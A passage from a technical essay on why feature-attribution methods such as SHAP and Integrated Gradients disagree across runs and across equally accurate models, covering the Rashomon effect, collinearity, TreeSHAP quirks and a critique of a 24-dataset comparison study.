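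The theorem concerns what one kind of method can reveal about a model's local behavior. It doesn't compare methods, so Sarpong and Commey go too far when they cite it as proof that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. The plain gradient is not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always be used to determine whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature.

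A worst-case theorem might have little bearing on the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, with different random seeds but similar accuracy. For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied single features by up to 10 percent of their range and recorded the outputs. They then tested how well the attributions predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning that it varied more than in 80 percent of comparable tests. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably.

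This makes the failures in Spieker and colleagues' perturbation tests less surprising. If SHAP scores contain so little information about small changes, even exact scores would often fail such tests.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first, then querying the model directly. To find out whether a small rise in creatinine would change a prediction, an analyst can raise the value and run the model again. This takes many more runs when many features can change together. In their example with ten features, detecting sensitivity more than 90 percent of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs.

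### Separating noise from differences between models

Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about a model only to the extent that the methods share certain choices. These are the baseline, the perturbation distribution, the path from the baseline to the case (for methods like Integrated Gradients) and the value function, which is the rule for what the model predicts when some features are missing. They propose four steps for investigating a disagreement:

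1. Check that both methods explain the same output, such as a probability, and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare the value functions and the baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger computing budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if it survives these checks.

Their principle is slightly too strong. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients are based on different choices, but if the gradient is near zero and the Integrated Gradients score is large, an analyst learns that the model's response has leveled off, though not whether the model is wrong. The four steps are a sensible safeguard against false alarms.

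The same steps work for comparing two models, but using SHAP for both isn't always enough. One version of the SHAP algorithm for tree ensembles fills in missing features using the splits the trees learned in training. An analyst who uses this version for a tree ensemble and ordinary SHAP for a logistic regression has used two different value functions, even though both sets of results are called SHAP values.

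Hwang and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much SHAP varies by itself. They used separate random seeds for training the model and for drawing the background data. Changing only the background seed shows how much the scores vary for one model, while changing only the training seed shows how much they vary between retrained versions. The models were decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network, one of them a transformer for tabular data. Each explanation used 100 background cases, a common choice in SHAP's documentation. Five runs per case gave ten pairs to compare.

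To judge whether a difference was large, Hwang and colleagues built null models that generate random explanations. For distances, the null model divides a fixed total of 0.4 randomly among the features. For rankings, it shuffles a shared order so that the probability of a ranking with $m$ pairs of features out of order is proportional to $q^m$, with $q$ between 0.3 and 0.5. They counted two runs as disagreeing if their difference exceeded the smallest average difference the null model produced.

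This calibration matters less than it seems for the top three features, because any change in them counted as a disagreement on the German credit data. If two runs differ in one of the three, their Jaccard distance is already 0.5, well above the threshold of 0.298. The table gives the transformer's results when only the explanation seed changed and the background cases were drawn at random.

| Dataset | Cases | Features | Pairs of runs with different top-three features | Pairs of runs with different leading features | Cases whose leading feature changed at least once in five runs |
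|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| German credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |
| Virginia incomes | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | – | – |

On the Give Me Some Credit data, which concern serious payment delinquency, two SHAP runs on the same model gave different leading features 43 percent of the time. So if an analyst ran SHAP once on each of two models, finding different leading features would be very weak evidence that the models differ. The same finding on the diabetes data would be stronger evidence.

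Explanations of the same model can vary widely between runs when the data has many features. Hwang and colleagues also tested two neural networks on heart arrhythmia data with 278 features, close to the 321 in the kidney dataset. Running the explanation method twice on the same model gave a different top feature in 34 to 38 percent of comparisons, and a different set of top three features in 78 to 84 percent. These explanations kept only ten features each, so the result may not hold for explanations that score every feature.

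On the two small datasets, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did. On the two large datasets, rerunning SHAP changed them more. SHAP itself doesn't necessarily become noisier as datasets grow, since for the transformer, the income data had the lowest rate of top-three changes of all four datasets. Retraining seems to matter less there because more training data make the retrained models more alike. With only two small and two large datasets, the effect of size is hard to separate from other differences, such as how rare the positive cases are.

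A confident prediction doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions (a probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1) with uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). Explanations generally varied more for the uncertain predictions, but on the Give Me Some Credit data, they varied as much or more for the confident ones in several types of model, possibly because many features have similar, small scores that slight changes can reorder.

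Alice, the refused loan applicant in their opening example, had a predicted probability of bad credit of 0.94. Over five runs, the score for her existing credit lines ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank ranged from second to eleventh. No feature ranked in her top three in four or more runs. Her case is extreme, because the median applicant in the same dataset had three features that did.

More computation can reduce much of this noise. Using 1,600 background cases instead of 100 cut the rate of top-three changes on the Give Me Some Credit data from 49 to 19 percent. On the diabetes data, using the entire training set as background reduced the rate to about zero. On the German credit data, the rate for the neural networks was still 9 to 13 percent with the entire training set, because SHAP had to sample from the $2^{16}$ subsets of features.

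An analyst can get stable results with less computation by replacing the background cases with the centers of clusters found by the k-means algorithm. Repeated runs then agree much more often, but their scores can differ from the ones the analyst wanted. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit data, 89 percent of these explanations had different top-three features from an explanation that used the full training set as background, compared with only 6 percent of explanations that used random background cases.

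### What remains after removing the noise

Defenders of cross-model comparison can fairly reply that if an analyst fixes the method and the background data and measures how much the scores vary between runs, any difference beyond that variation must come from the models. Exact SHAP scores depend only on the model's outputs, the case and the background data, so two models with different exact scores for the same case and background data must give different outputs for some input. Hwang and colleagues themselves accept that different explanations of retrained models may reflect genuine differences in behavior.

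For the squared Euclidean distance, the remainder is easy to calculate. Let $D_{AB}$ be the average squared distance between a run on model A and a run on model B, and let $D_{AA}$ and $D_{BB}$ be the averages for two runs on the same model. If every run draws its background cases independently, the noise in the runs adds up, and

$$\lVert\bar\phi_A-\bar\phi_B\rVert^2=D_{AB}-\tfrac12\,(D_{AA}+D_{BB})$$

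Here $\bar\phi_A$ and $\bar\phi_B$ are the scores averaged over many runs. If $D_{AB}$ is 0.10, $D_{AA}$ is 0.04 and $D_{BB}$ is 0.02, then 0.03 of the 0.10 is noise and the other 0.07 comes from the models. This subtraction doesn't work for top-three overlap, so an analyst has to average the scores first and then compare the rankings.

This reply shows that the explanation method doesn't cause all of the divergence between models' explanations, but it doesn't show that the rest matters for patients. Some of the rest may reflect different risk estimates, because Hwang and colleagues compared explanations for every test case, including any for which the retrained models made different predictions.

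SHAP tests models on mixtures of the patient's values and background values, so explanations may also disagree because the models differ on inputs far from any real case. Suppose two features are always equal in real patients, and one model outputs the first while the other outputs the second. The models give the same prediction for every real patient, but with a baseline of (0, 0), their SHAP scores for a patient at (1, 1) are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Real features are rarely identical, but many are collinear. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

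Unrealistic mixtures can also hide bad behavior. Sarpong and Commey describe attacks in which researchers trained a model that discriminated against real people but made fair predictions on the artificial inputs that SHAP and LIME generate, so its explanations looked harmless. An analyst who compared this model's attributions with those of a fair model might find little divergence, even though one of the two discriminated.

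### Training models to produce agreement

If disagreement between explanations were a sign of bad reasoning, removing it should require better reasoning. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained neural networks to make explanation methods agree, which provides a way to test this. They added a penalty for disagreement to the usual training objective:

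$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{consensus}}$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ measures prediction errors, and $L_{\text{consensus}}$ grows as the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients become less correlated, in both their scores and the ranks of those scores. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on agreement.

The training worked on three tabular datasets covering bank marketing, Californian housing and electricity. On the housing data with $\lambda=0.5$, the share of feature pairs that the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients put in the same order rose from 87 to 96 percent. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which the penalty didn't include, it rose from 56 to 79 percent. Accuracy fell as agreement rose, by less than two percentage points in the main example from the electricity data. The networks still outperformed linear models.

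Agreement increased while the predictions became slightly worse. The penalty contains no information about which features have a stable connection with the outcome, so there was no reason to expect it to remove shortcuts. Schwarzschild and colleagues don't claim that it removes them. They treat agreement as a practical benefit because it makes the choice of explanation method matter less.

To check whether the explanations had become meaningless, the researchers added random features with no predictive value and counted how often one appeared among the top five. For LIME on the electricity data, this happened in 11.8 percent of cases with ordinary training and 9.1 percent with the penalty. For SmoothGrad on the bank data, it fell from 43.1 percent to less than 1 percent. The explanations evidently still distinguished useful features from noise. But a shortcut predicts the label in the training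 data, so this test couldn't show whether the networks relied on shortcuts.

The experiment is also evidence against the view that disagreement comes entirely from the explanation method. Disagreement fell even though the explanation methods stayed the same and only the networks changed. As training put more weight on agreement, the networks became closer to linear, which brings the slope at a case closer to the average slope along the path from the baseline. But linearity wasn't the whole explanation. Schwarzschild and colleagues made other networks similarly close to linear with weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small, and agreement hardly improved.

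Disagreement between methods thus depends partly on the shape of the model's response, but a model with a simple response can still rely on unsound evidence. If a linear model predicted kidney injury only from whether a laboratory value was "unknown", all six methods would rank that feature first, yet the model could still fail in a hospital that tests every patient.

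## The case that accurate models can differ without error

Even when two models' explanations diverge because the models really rely on different features, and not because of noise or mismatched baselines, neither model has to be making a mistake. One doctor may diagnose kidney injury from a blood test and another from a drop in urine output, and both may be right. On this view, a divergence between accurate models shows only that the data support more than one way of reaching the answer.

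The idea that accurate models can differ without error comes from Leo Breiman. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) criticized statisticians for assuming that a particular kind of model had generated their data and then drawing conclusions from it. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear model, and many of the resulting models may fit almost equally well but differ in which variables matter. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that statisticians therefore could not determine which of the models had generated the data. The same reasoning applies to attributions. If creatinine ranks first in one accurate model and fifth in another, the difference does not prove that either model is wrong.

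### Two copies of one fact

Suppose a hospital's laboratory system ($x_1$) and ward chart ($x_2$) both record whether a patient's creatinine is raised. The entries match for every patient in the data. The table shows five models that predict kidney injury from these entries, with SHAP scores for a patient at (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0).

| Model | Output at (0, 0) | Output at (1, 1) | SHAP scores at (1, 1) | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) |
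|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory entry, $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Chart entry, $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two | 0 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 only if both are 1 | 0 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if either is 1 | 0 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |

The laboratory, chart and average models have different attributions, and all three are faithful. Changing $x_1$ from 1 to 0 lowers the laboratory model's output by 1 and the average model's by 0.5, and leaves the chart model's output unchanged. Yet the models make identical predictions for every patient in the data, so if one is right about a patient, they all are. More patients with matching entries would not help anyone choose between the models. That would take a patient whose entries differ and whose outcome is known.

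Conversely, the last three models have identical attributions at (1, 1) but make different predictions for a patient with mismatched entries. An analyst who compared only those attributions would miss this difference, so matching attributions don't show that two models will behave alike.

SHAP gives the laboratory and chart models different scores only because it evaluates them on mixed inputs like (1, 0). If it instead filled in missing entries only with values that occur alongside the known ones, all five models would get the same scores. The same is true of any models that give the same outputs on all realistic cases, because this version of SHAP uses only their outputs on those cases.

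Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, developed a way to measure how much accurate models can differ. They measure the Rashomon set's tolerance from a reference model, which might be a flowchart that an emergency room already uses, instead of from the best model in the class. To test how much a model relies on a feature, they replace each patient's value with that of another patient chosen at random. This makes the feature useless for prediction but leaves its overall distribution unchanged. Model reliance is the ratio of the error after this switch to the original error:

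$$MR(f)=\frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}$$

A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means the model's error doubles without it. Model class reliance is the range of this ratio across all models in the Rashomon set.

In the hospital example, suppose half the patients have raised creatinine, and kidney injury develops in 90 percent of them and 10 percent of the others. The laboratory, average and chart models all have a squared error of 0.1. Switching the laboratory entries raises the error to 0.5 for the laboratory model and 0.175 for the average model, and leaves it at 0.1 for the chart model. Their reliance on the laboratory entry is therefore 5, 1.75 and 1, respectively. If these were the only good models, model class reliance would run from 1 to 5, so a good model may depend heavily on the laboratory entry or not use it at all.

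The range is more informative when every good model falls on the same side of a threshold. Fisher and colleagues used it to study COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They couldn't inspect the tool, so they took flexible models that predicted its scores well and measured how much any of them could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the well-performing models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, but researchers don't need to know which one.

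Sound models can also rely on features that carry different information. Suppose half of all patients have kidney injury, and that creatinine and urine output each classify 80 percent of patients correctly, with independent errors. If a creatinine model and a urine model both label a patient high-risk, the probability of injury is $0.64/(0.64+0.04)$, or about 94 percent. If both models had used creatinine, the second would have added no information and the probability would be 80 percent. In this case, predictions that agree are more reliable when the attributions differ, the opposite of what we'd expect if differing attributions were a sign of error.

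### The Attribution Impossibility

Data analysts often want a single list of the most important features that holds for every good model. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that such a list can't exist when good models rank features in opposite orders. The theorem concerns three properties of a ranking:

- **Faithful:** the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the first is more important in the model it explains.
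- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties. (This is not the completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the sum of the scores.)

A feature's importance here is its average absolute attribution over many cases, but the same argument applies to attributions for a single case. Suppose income is more important than debt in one credit model, and debt is more important than income in another. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say income above debt. A stable ranking must then keep that order for the second model, but a ranking faithful to the second model must place debt above income, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to both models.

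The proof assumes only that two such models exist. It doesn't use correlation or accuracy, and according to an appendix to the paper, the result is trivial once the models disagree. Collinearity matters because it makes this assumption likely to hold for accurate models. If income and debt are interchangeable in the data, an analyst can swap their roles in any model that relies more on income. The new model is equally accurate but relies more on debt.

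The importance ranking of two correlated features is unstable only if the features are also about equally important. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumor size have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped 48 percent of the time when the researchers retrained the model with a new random seed. Another pair has a correlation of 0.82 but flipped only 2 percent of the time, because one feature is clearly more important. In a set of loan records, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, and their order was stable. The paper therefore overstates its result in claiming that ordinary training makes opposite rankings inevitable at any positive correlation. Its proof of that claim works only if the features are interchangeable.

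Other results in the paper depend on additional assumptions. For gradient-boosted trees, it derives that the feature a model happens to use first will be $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as important as the feature that could have taken its place, where $\rho$ is their correlation. The derivation assumes a particular formula for how often the trees split on each feature, and that importance is proportional to the number of splits. At a correlation of 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.3, but the measured ratio of splits was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. A computer proof checker verified that the formula follows from the assumptions, so the mismatch shows that the assumptions describe real trees poorly.

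### How often retraining changes the ranking

The researchers trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets to find out how common unstable rankings are, using XGBoost, a popular program for gradient boosting. They looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 and counted a dataset as unstable if more than 10 percent of its models ranked at least one such pair in the opposite order from the majority. By this standard, 52 datasets, or 68 percent, were unstable.

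A dataset could count toward the survey's 68 percent because two minor features swapped places, so the survey doesn't support the paper's introduction, which says the "most important feature" changed in that share of datasets. Datasets with many features also had more chances to qualify because they have many more pairs. The rate was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent for the rest.

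The result also depends on how randomness entered the training. In the survey, each tree was trained on a random 80 percent of the cases and 80 percent of the features, and the seed determined which ones. When the researchers turned this sampling off in another experiment, all 50 seeds gave identical rankings. But rankings still changed when they kept the sampling off and trained each model on a different 80 percent of the data, so the instability doesn't come only from XGBoost's settings.

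Some of the paper's other experiments changed the split between training and test data along with the seed, which inflated the apparent instability. On the breast cancer data, 162 of 435 feature pairs were unstable when the split varied and 102 when it was fixed.

A test with neural networks gives better evidence that the models themselves differ. The researchers found that 11 percent of feature pairs were unstable when they reran SHAP on one network with different background cases, compared with 87 percent across 20 networks trained from different starting points. SHAP's own noise therefore explains little of the divergence on this dataset.

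### Testing pairs and averaging models

The paper recommends a test for deciding whether two features have a meaningful order. An analyst trains $M$ models and calculates the difference in importance between the two features in each. With $\bar D$ as the average difference and $s$ as its standard deviation across models, the test statistic is

$$Z=\frac{|\bar D|}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

Suppose that in five models, income's importance score minus debt's is 0.05, −0.02, 0.04, −0.03 and 0.01. The average difference is 0.01 and the standard deviation is about 0.035, so $Z$ is about 0.63. This is below the threshold of 1.96, so the ranking of the two features is unreliable. For such pairs, the paper recommends averaging the importance scores of at least 25 models and reporting a tie if the features are still indistinguishable.

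Passing the test shows only that a pair's average order is reliable, but the paper treats the order itself as stable. By the paper's formula, the chance that a single model has the reverse order is $\Phi(-Z/\sqrt{M})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a pair barely passes with 25 models, about 35 percent of single models will have the reverse order.

Averaging makes rankings more repeatable. In simulated data, using 25 models cut the rate of reversals from 16–19 percent to 3–4 percent. But for the two measures of tumor size, the rate fell only from 45 to 30 percent, and the paper's formula implies that reducing it to 5 percent would take about 120 models.

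A more basic limitation is that the average describes what a training procedure tends to produce, while a refused loan applicant wants to know about the model that made the decision. In a simulation with five correlated income features, the top reason for refusal varied across 25 models for 43 percent of the 6,602 refused applicants. The paper suggests that a lender could tell an applicant that income and debt were jointly the main factors. If the lender's model used only income, that statement would be stable but wrong about the decision. The paper does recommend reporting the single model's scores, with a warning, for debugging a model in use.

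Many business researchers use model explanations to infer relationships in data. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) studied whether the explanations recover the true relationships. They simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, so they knew how much each feature mattered. For each dataset, they selected the ten best models, all within three percentage points of one another in accuracy, and ranked the features by average absolute SHAP score.

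The gap between a feature's highest and lowest rank averaged about 10 percent of the number of features, or two places in a list of 20. Some gaps were much larger. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another.

Wang and colleagues also found that SHAP rankings tended to match the true ranking better when the ten models' rankings were more similar. Across the datasets, the correlation was 0.79, compared with only 0.09 for similarity between the models' predictions. This is the best evidence here against dismissing divergence as harmless, since it shows that an analyst should trust any one explanation less as a guide to the data when accurate models produce different rankings.

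However, a model's predictions can be right even if its ranking differs from the true one. A model that uses a stand-in for the true cause can predict well as long as the two occur together. Part of the correlation is also expected, because if each model's ranking is the true ranking plus noise, more noise will make the rankings differ more from each other and from the truth. Models can also agree on a wrong ranking if they all rely on the same misleading feature.

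The study also suggests that collinearity only partly accounts for the disagreement between explanations. Feature correlation was the only data property that significantly reduced agreement, but its effect was small. The ten models could also come from different model classes, which may have contributed to the disagreement. Averaging their explanations made SHAP better at showing whether a feature raises or lowers the outcome, but it still failed badly on some datasets.

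### Keeping what accurate models share

In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) keep only the statements about feature importance that hold in every good model, instead of averaging away the differences. The result is a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs of features unordered.

An example of the method uses five neural networks trained on simulated data with four features. In the true formula, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have identical roles, $x_3$ has a smaller role and $x_4$ has none. The case being explained has the same value for all four features, so there is no reason to rank $x_1$ and $x_2$ differently.

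| Feature | Average SHAP score | Rank in the five networks |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ | 4.65 | First in four, second in one |
| $x_1$ | 3.90 | First in one, second in four |
| $x_3$ | 2.23 | Third in all five |
| $x_4$ | −0.15 | Fourth in all five |

Averaging the scores or the ranks puts $x_2$ ahead of $x_1$, but that order is an accident of training. Only one of the five networks reversed it, and that network had the second-lowest error, so its accuracy is no reason to ignore it. The partial order puts $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, and $x_3$ above $x_4$, but leaves $x_1$ and $x_2$ unordered.

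Five networks are a small sample of the good models that exist. For linear and additive models, kernel ridge regression (a method for fitting smooth curves) and random forests, Laberge and colleagues can check whether a statement holds for every model within the error tolerance. They also prove that if one feature is above another in their partial order, it also ranks higher by average score or average rank. The partial order is therefore more cautious than those rankings. A looser tolerance can make it more cautious still, because it admits more models and each new model can only remove statements.

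The same approach works in the hospital example. The five models differ on whether the laboratory entry matters more than the chart entry, but in every model the two scores add up to 1. An analyst can therefore say that raised creatinine accounts for the whole prediction without saying which record of it matters more.

### When the correlation breaks

People who see divergence as a warning can accept all of this and still object that equally accurate models may not be equally safe. The two models are equally accurate only while the chart and laboratory entries match. If the ward's chart becomes unreliable, the chart model will start making mistakes that the laboratory model avoids.

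D'Amour (2021) makes this objection in *Revisiting Rashomon*, a commentary on Breiman's paper. He led the research on underspecification, in which models with nearly the same test accuracy behaved very differently under stress tests. He compares the Rashomon effect to a problem in causal inference, where several causal models can fit the same observations, so the data can't determine which is correct.

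Breiman suggested averaging over the models, but D'Amour argues that this does not solve the basic problem, because averaging contradictory causal models rarely gives the right answer. In his experiments, averaging sometimes helped, but when the models' stress-test results varied widely, the average could do worse than the best single model. In the hospital example, the average model outputs 0.5 for every patient with mismatched entries, even if the laboratory entry is always correct. D'Amour recommends stating more precisely what a model must do, using knowledge of the subject and collecting better data.

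Features can be correlated for different reasons, so interpreting a difference in attributions requires knowledge of the subject. A fixed conversion links creatinine in milligrams per deciliter to creatinine in micromoles per liter, so no patient can have a high value on one scale and a normal value on the other. Values that nurses copy from the laboratory's system into a chart will match the originals unless someone makes a copying error. Raised creatinine may also be correlated with orders for a repeat test, but only while doctors keep the same habits, which may differ at another hospital. In each case, one model's attribution scores could be (1, 0) and the other's (0, 1). The scores don't show whether the difference is harmless or likely to cause errors at another hospital.

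Defenders of the view that accurate models can differ without error have to concede that equal accuracy on familiar data doesn't show that both models are sound, and that if the models later give a patient opposite labels, one of them is wrong. They can still maintain that a difference in explanations alone doesn't identify the worse model, or show that the features the models rely on will ever indicate different labels.

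They also have to concede that methods for summarizing many models can hide the faulty ones. Suppose five of 25 accurate models rely on whether a doctor ordered a repeat test, each giving it an importance score of 0.5, and the other 20 ignore it. The average score is 0.1, which makes the repeat test look minor. A partial order would rank the repeat test above creatinine only if all 25 models did, so it would also not show that five of them depend on it.

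An analyst looking for such models needs to see the extremes, which retraining with new seeds may miss. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (Li, Deng and Barnard) proposes a method that searches for a small set of accurate models whose attributions differ as much as possible. On a synthetic task and five real datasets, it found a range of attributions at least comparable to that of exhaustive methods, with up to about 100 times fewer models. The search can find an accurate model that relies on repeat tests, but deciding whether that reliance is a mistake still requires data from patients for whom repeat tests and creatinine suggest different predictions.

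## Do models that give the same answer rely on different evidence?

A difference in attributions can reveal a mistake only if the models themselves differ. People who see divergence as a warning and those who see it as harmless both assume this, but people who blame the explanation method doubt it. For SHAP, arithmetic can resolve part of that doubt.

### What a difference in SHAP scores proves

SHAP computes its scores from a model's outputs on mixtures of a patient's values and values from background data. If two models have different exact SHAP scores for the same patient, with the same background data and the same kind of output explained, they must give different outputs for at least one of these mixtures.

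The size of the gap also shows how far apart the models must be. Suppose two models' outputs never differ by more than $\delta$ on any mixture. Each average $v(S)$ then differs by at most $\delta$, and the change when a feature joins $S$ differs by at most $2\delta$. A SHAP score is a weighted average of those changes, so

$$|\phi_i^A-\phi_i^B|\le 2\delta$$

The two kidney models in the first section gave age scores of 0.10 and 0.44. This gap of 0.34 is possible only if the models' risk estimates differ by at least 17 percentage points on some mixture.

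That mixture may be a patient who could never exist, with a child's heart rate and an 80-year-old's diagnoses. Two models can have opposite SHAP scores and still agree on every real patient, as with the laboratory and chart entries that always match. To tell whether a difference in scores matters, an analyst has to find the mixtures on which the models' outputs diverge and check whether any real patients resemble them.

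The proof also requires exact scores. SHAP software usually estimates them by sampling, which Hwang and colleagues identify as a source of variation between reruns. The proof does not hold for path-dependent TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree ensembles, because its scores depend on how a tree is built as well as on what it predicts. When a feature is missing, the method follows both branches of each split on that feature and weights them by how many training patients went each way.

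Suppose two decision trees each predict kidney injury only if creatinine is raised and urine output is low. Of 100 training patients, 40 have both signs, 40 have neither, 10 have only raised creatinine, and 10 have only low urine output. One tree splits on creatinine first and the other on urine output first, but they give the same prediction for every possible patient. Here are the scores for a patient with both signs.

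| Feature | TreeSHAP, creatinine split first | TreeSHAP, urine split first | Ordinary SHAP, either tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised creatinine | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Low urine output | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

In the first tree, the creatinine result alone leads to a branch where 40 of 50 patients have low urine output, so the tree's average output is 0.8. Knowing only the urine output means averaging the two creatinine branches equally, which gives 0.5. With neither feature, the average is 0.4. Creatinine's score is the average of $0.8-0.4$ and $1-0.5$, or 0.45.

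In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) built a similar pair of trees for which TreeSHAP gave different leading features on a non-negligible part of the data. In *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) proved that more background data doesn't necessarily fix the problem. They note that XGBoost and LightGBM, another popular program for boosted trees, both use this version.

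### A comparison across 24 datasets

In March 2026, Thackshanaramana published a large test of whether models that give the same answer also rely on the same evidence. For each of 24 tabular datasets, which had between 4 and 856 features, Thackshanaramana trained four tree ensembles and a logistic regression with default settings, each with three random seeds, for a total of 360 models. Thackshanaramana then selected test cases that all five models labeled the same way and compared the SHAP scores for each pair of models, which produced 93,510 comparisons.

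The Spearman correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 percent of the comparisons. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree ensembles and 0.415 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression.

| | XGBoost | LightGBM | CatBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.734 | – | – | – |
| CatBoost | 0.712 | 0.721 | – | – |
| Random forest | 0.612 | 0.587 | 0.595 | – |
| Logistic regression | 0.425 | 0.415 | 0.412 | 0.398 |

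On 20 of the datasets, 76.8 percent of pairs differed in at least one of their top three features, and 8.0 percent shared none of them. Thackshanaramana also looked at 200 people in census data for whom XGBoost and logistic regression predicted the same income bracket. XGBoost relied mostly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied mostly on education, sex and age. These lists overlap more than they appear to, because "relationship" has values such as husband and wife, which indicate both sex and marital status.

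A further experiment added neural networks.

| Pair | Average correlation | Pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana concludes that models' explanations differ mainly because of model class. This doesn't fit the neural networks well, since their explanations agreed with one another only slightly more than with those of trees. Thackshanaramana suspects that random initialization causes this low agreement and acknowledges that the study's theory doesn't cover it.

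### Problems with the comparison

Models that assign the same label can compute very different functions. Two models that estimate a defendant's risk at 0.51 and 0.99 both assign the label "high-risk", so the study counts them as agreeing. Its formal definition of equivalent models requires the same label for every case in the dataset, but the experiment only required it for the cases being compared. On average, all five models agreed on just 68 percent of test cases. The logistic regression was also less accurate, at 79.2 percent compared with 81.8 to 82.7 percent for the tree ensembles. These results show that the models were different functions, even without comparing their attributions.

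Thackshanaramana's central evidence is a smaller experiment on 20 datasets with fixed training data. XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.369, whereas two XGBoost models trained with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000 every time. Thackshanaramana infers that variation in training explains none of the gap. But XGBoost's documentation lists a default sampling share of 1 for both cases and features, so every tree uses all of them and changing the seed doesn't change the sample. The experiment therefore almost certainly compared each XGBoost model with a copy of itself. In earlier experiments on correlated features, XGBoost rankings were also identical across seeds when sampling was off, but differed when it was on.

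Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, left the sampling on. They trained 100 boosted-tree models on the same driving scenes to identify which nearby object caused a car's action, such as a pedestrian who made it stop. The models' performance was within 2 percent of one another. The researchers ranked 42 features by SHAP score and measured agreement with Kendall's $W$, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The average was 0.32. With $m$ models, $W$ converts to an average Spearman correlation between pairs:

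$$\bar\rho=\frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

For 100 models, this gives about 0.31, which is lower than Thackshanaramana's average for trees and logistic regression. The datasets are too different for a direct comparison, and some of the driving models picked different objects in the same scene, so their explanations concerned different inputs. $W$ was 0.40 for predictions that picked the object human annotators marked as relevant. The models also agreed much more on which features were most important than on the full ranking. Still, boosted trees clearly don't always agree with one another. The 32 graph neural networks in the same study agreed far less, with a $W$ of 0.07 overall and 0.14 for correct predictions.

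Another problem is that Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP, a sampling method, for the logistic regression. Thackshanaramana doesn't state which background data each method used, or whether the scores explained probabilities or log-odds. Switching from a probability $p$ to its log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, can change which feature ranks first for the same model.

For example, suppose a logistic regression puts a patient's risk at 50 percent, and there are four background patients. One differs from the patient only in having much lower creatinine, which reduces the log-odds by 8. The other three differ only in being younger, which reduces the log-odds by 2 in each case.

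| Feature | Score in log-odds | Score in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 8/4 = 2.0 | 0.50/4 = 0.12 |
| Age | (3 × 2)/4 = 1.5 | (3 × 0.38)/4 = 0.29 |

Creatinine ranks first on one scale and age on the other. The standard SHAP software explains boosted trees in log-odds by default, whereas analysts often give KernelSHAP a function that returns probabilities. If Thackshanaramana followed both practices, the three boosted ensembles were on a different scale from the logistic regression, which could have produced part of the gap. But scale can't explain all of it, because the software explains random forests in probabilities by default. The random forest and the logistic regression would therefore have shared a scale, yet their average correlation was the lowest, at 0.398. Some of the datasets also have more than two classes, including one of handwritten digits. SHAP gives separate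 scores for each class, and the study, which describes its task as binary, doesn't say which scores it compared.

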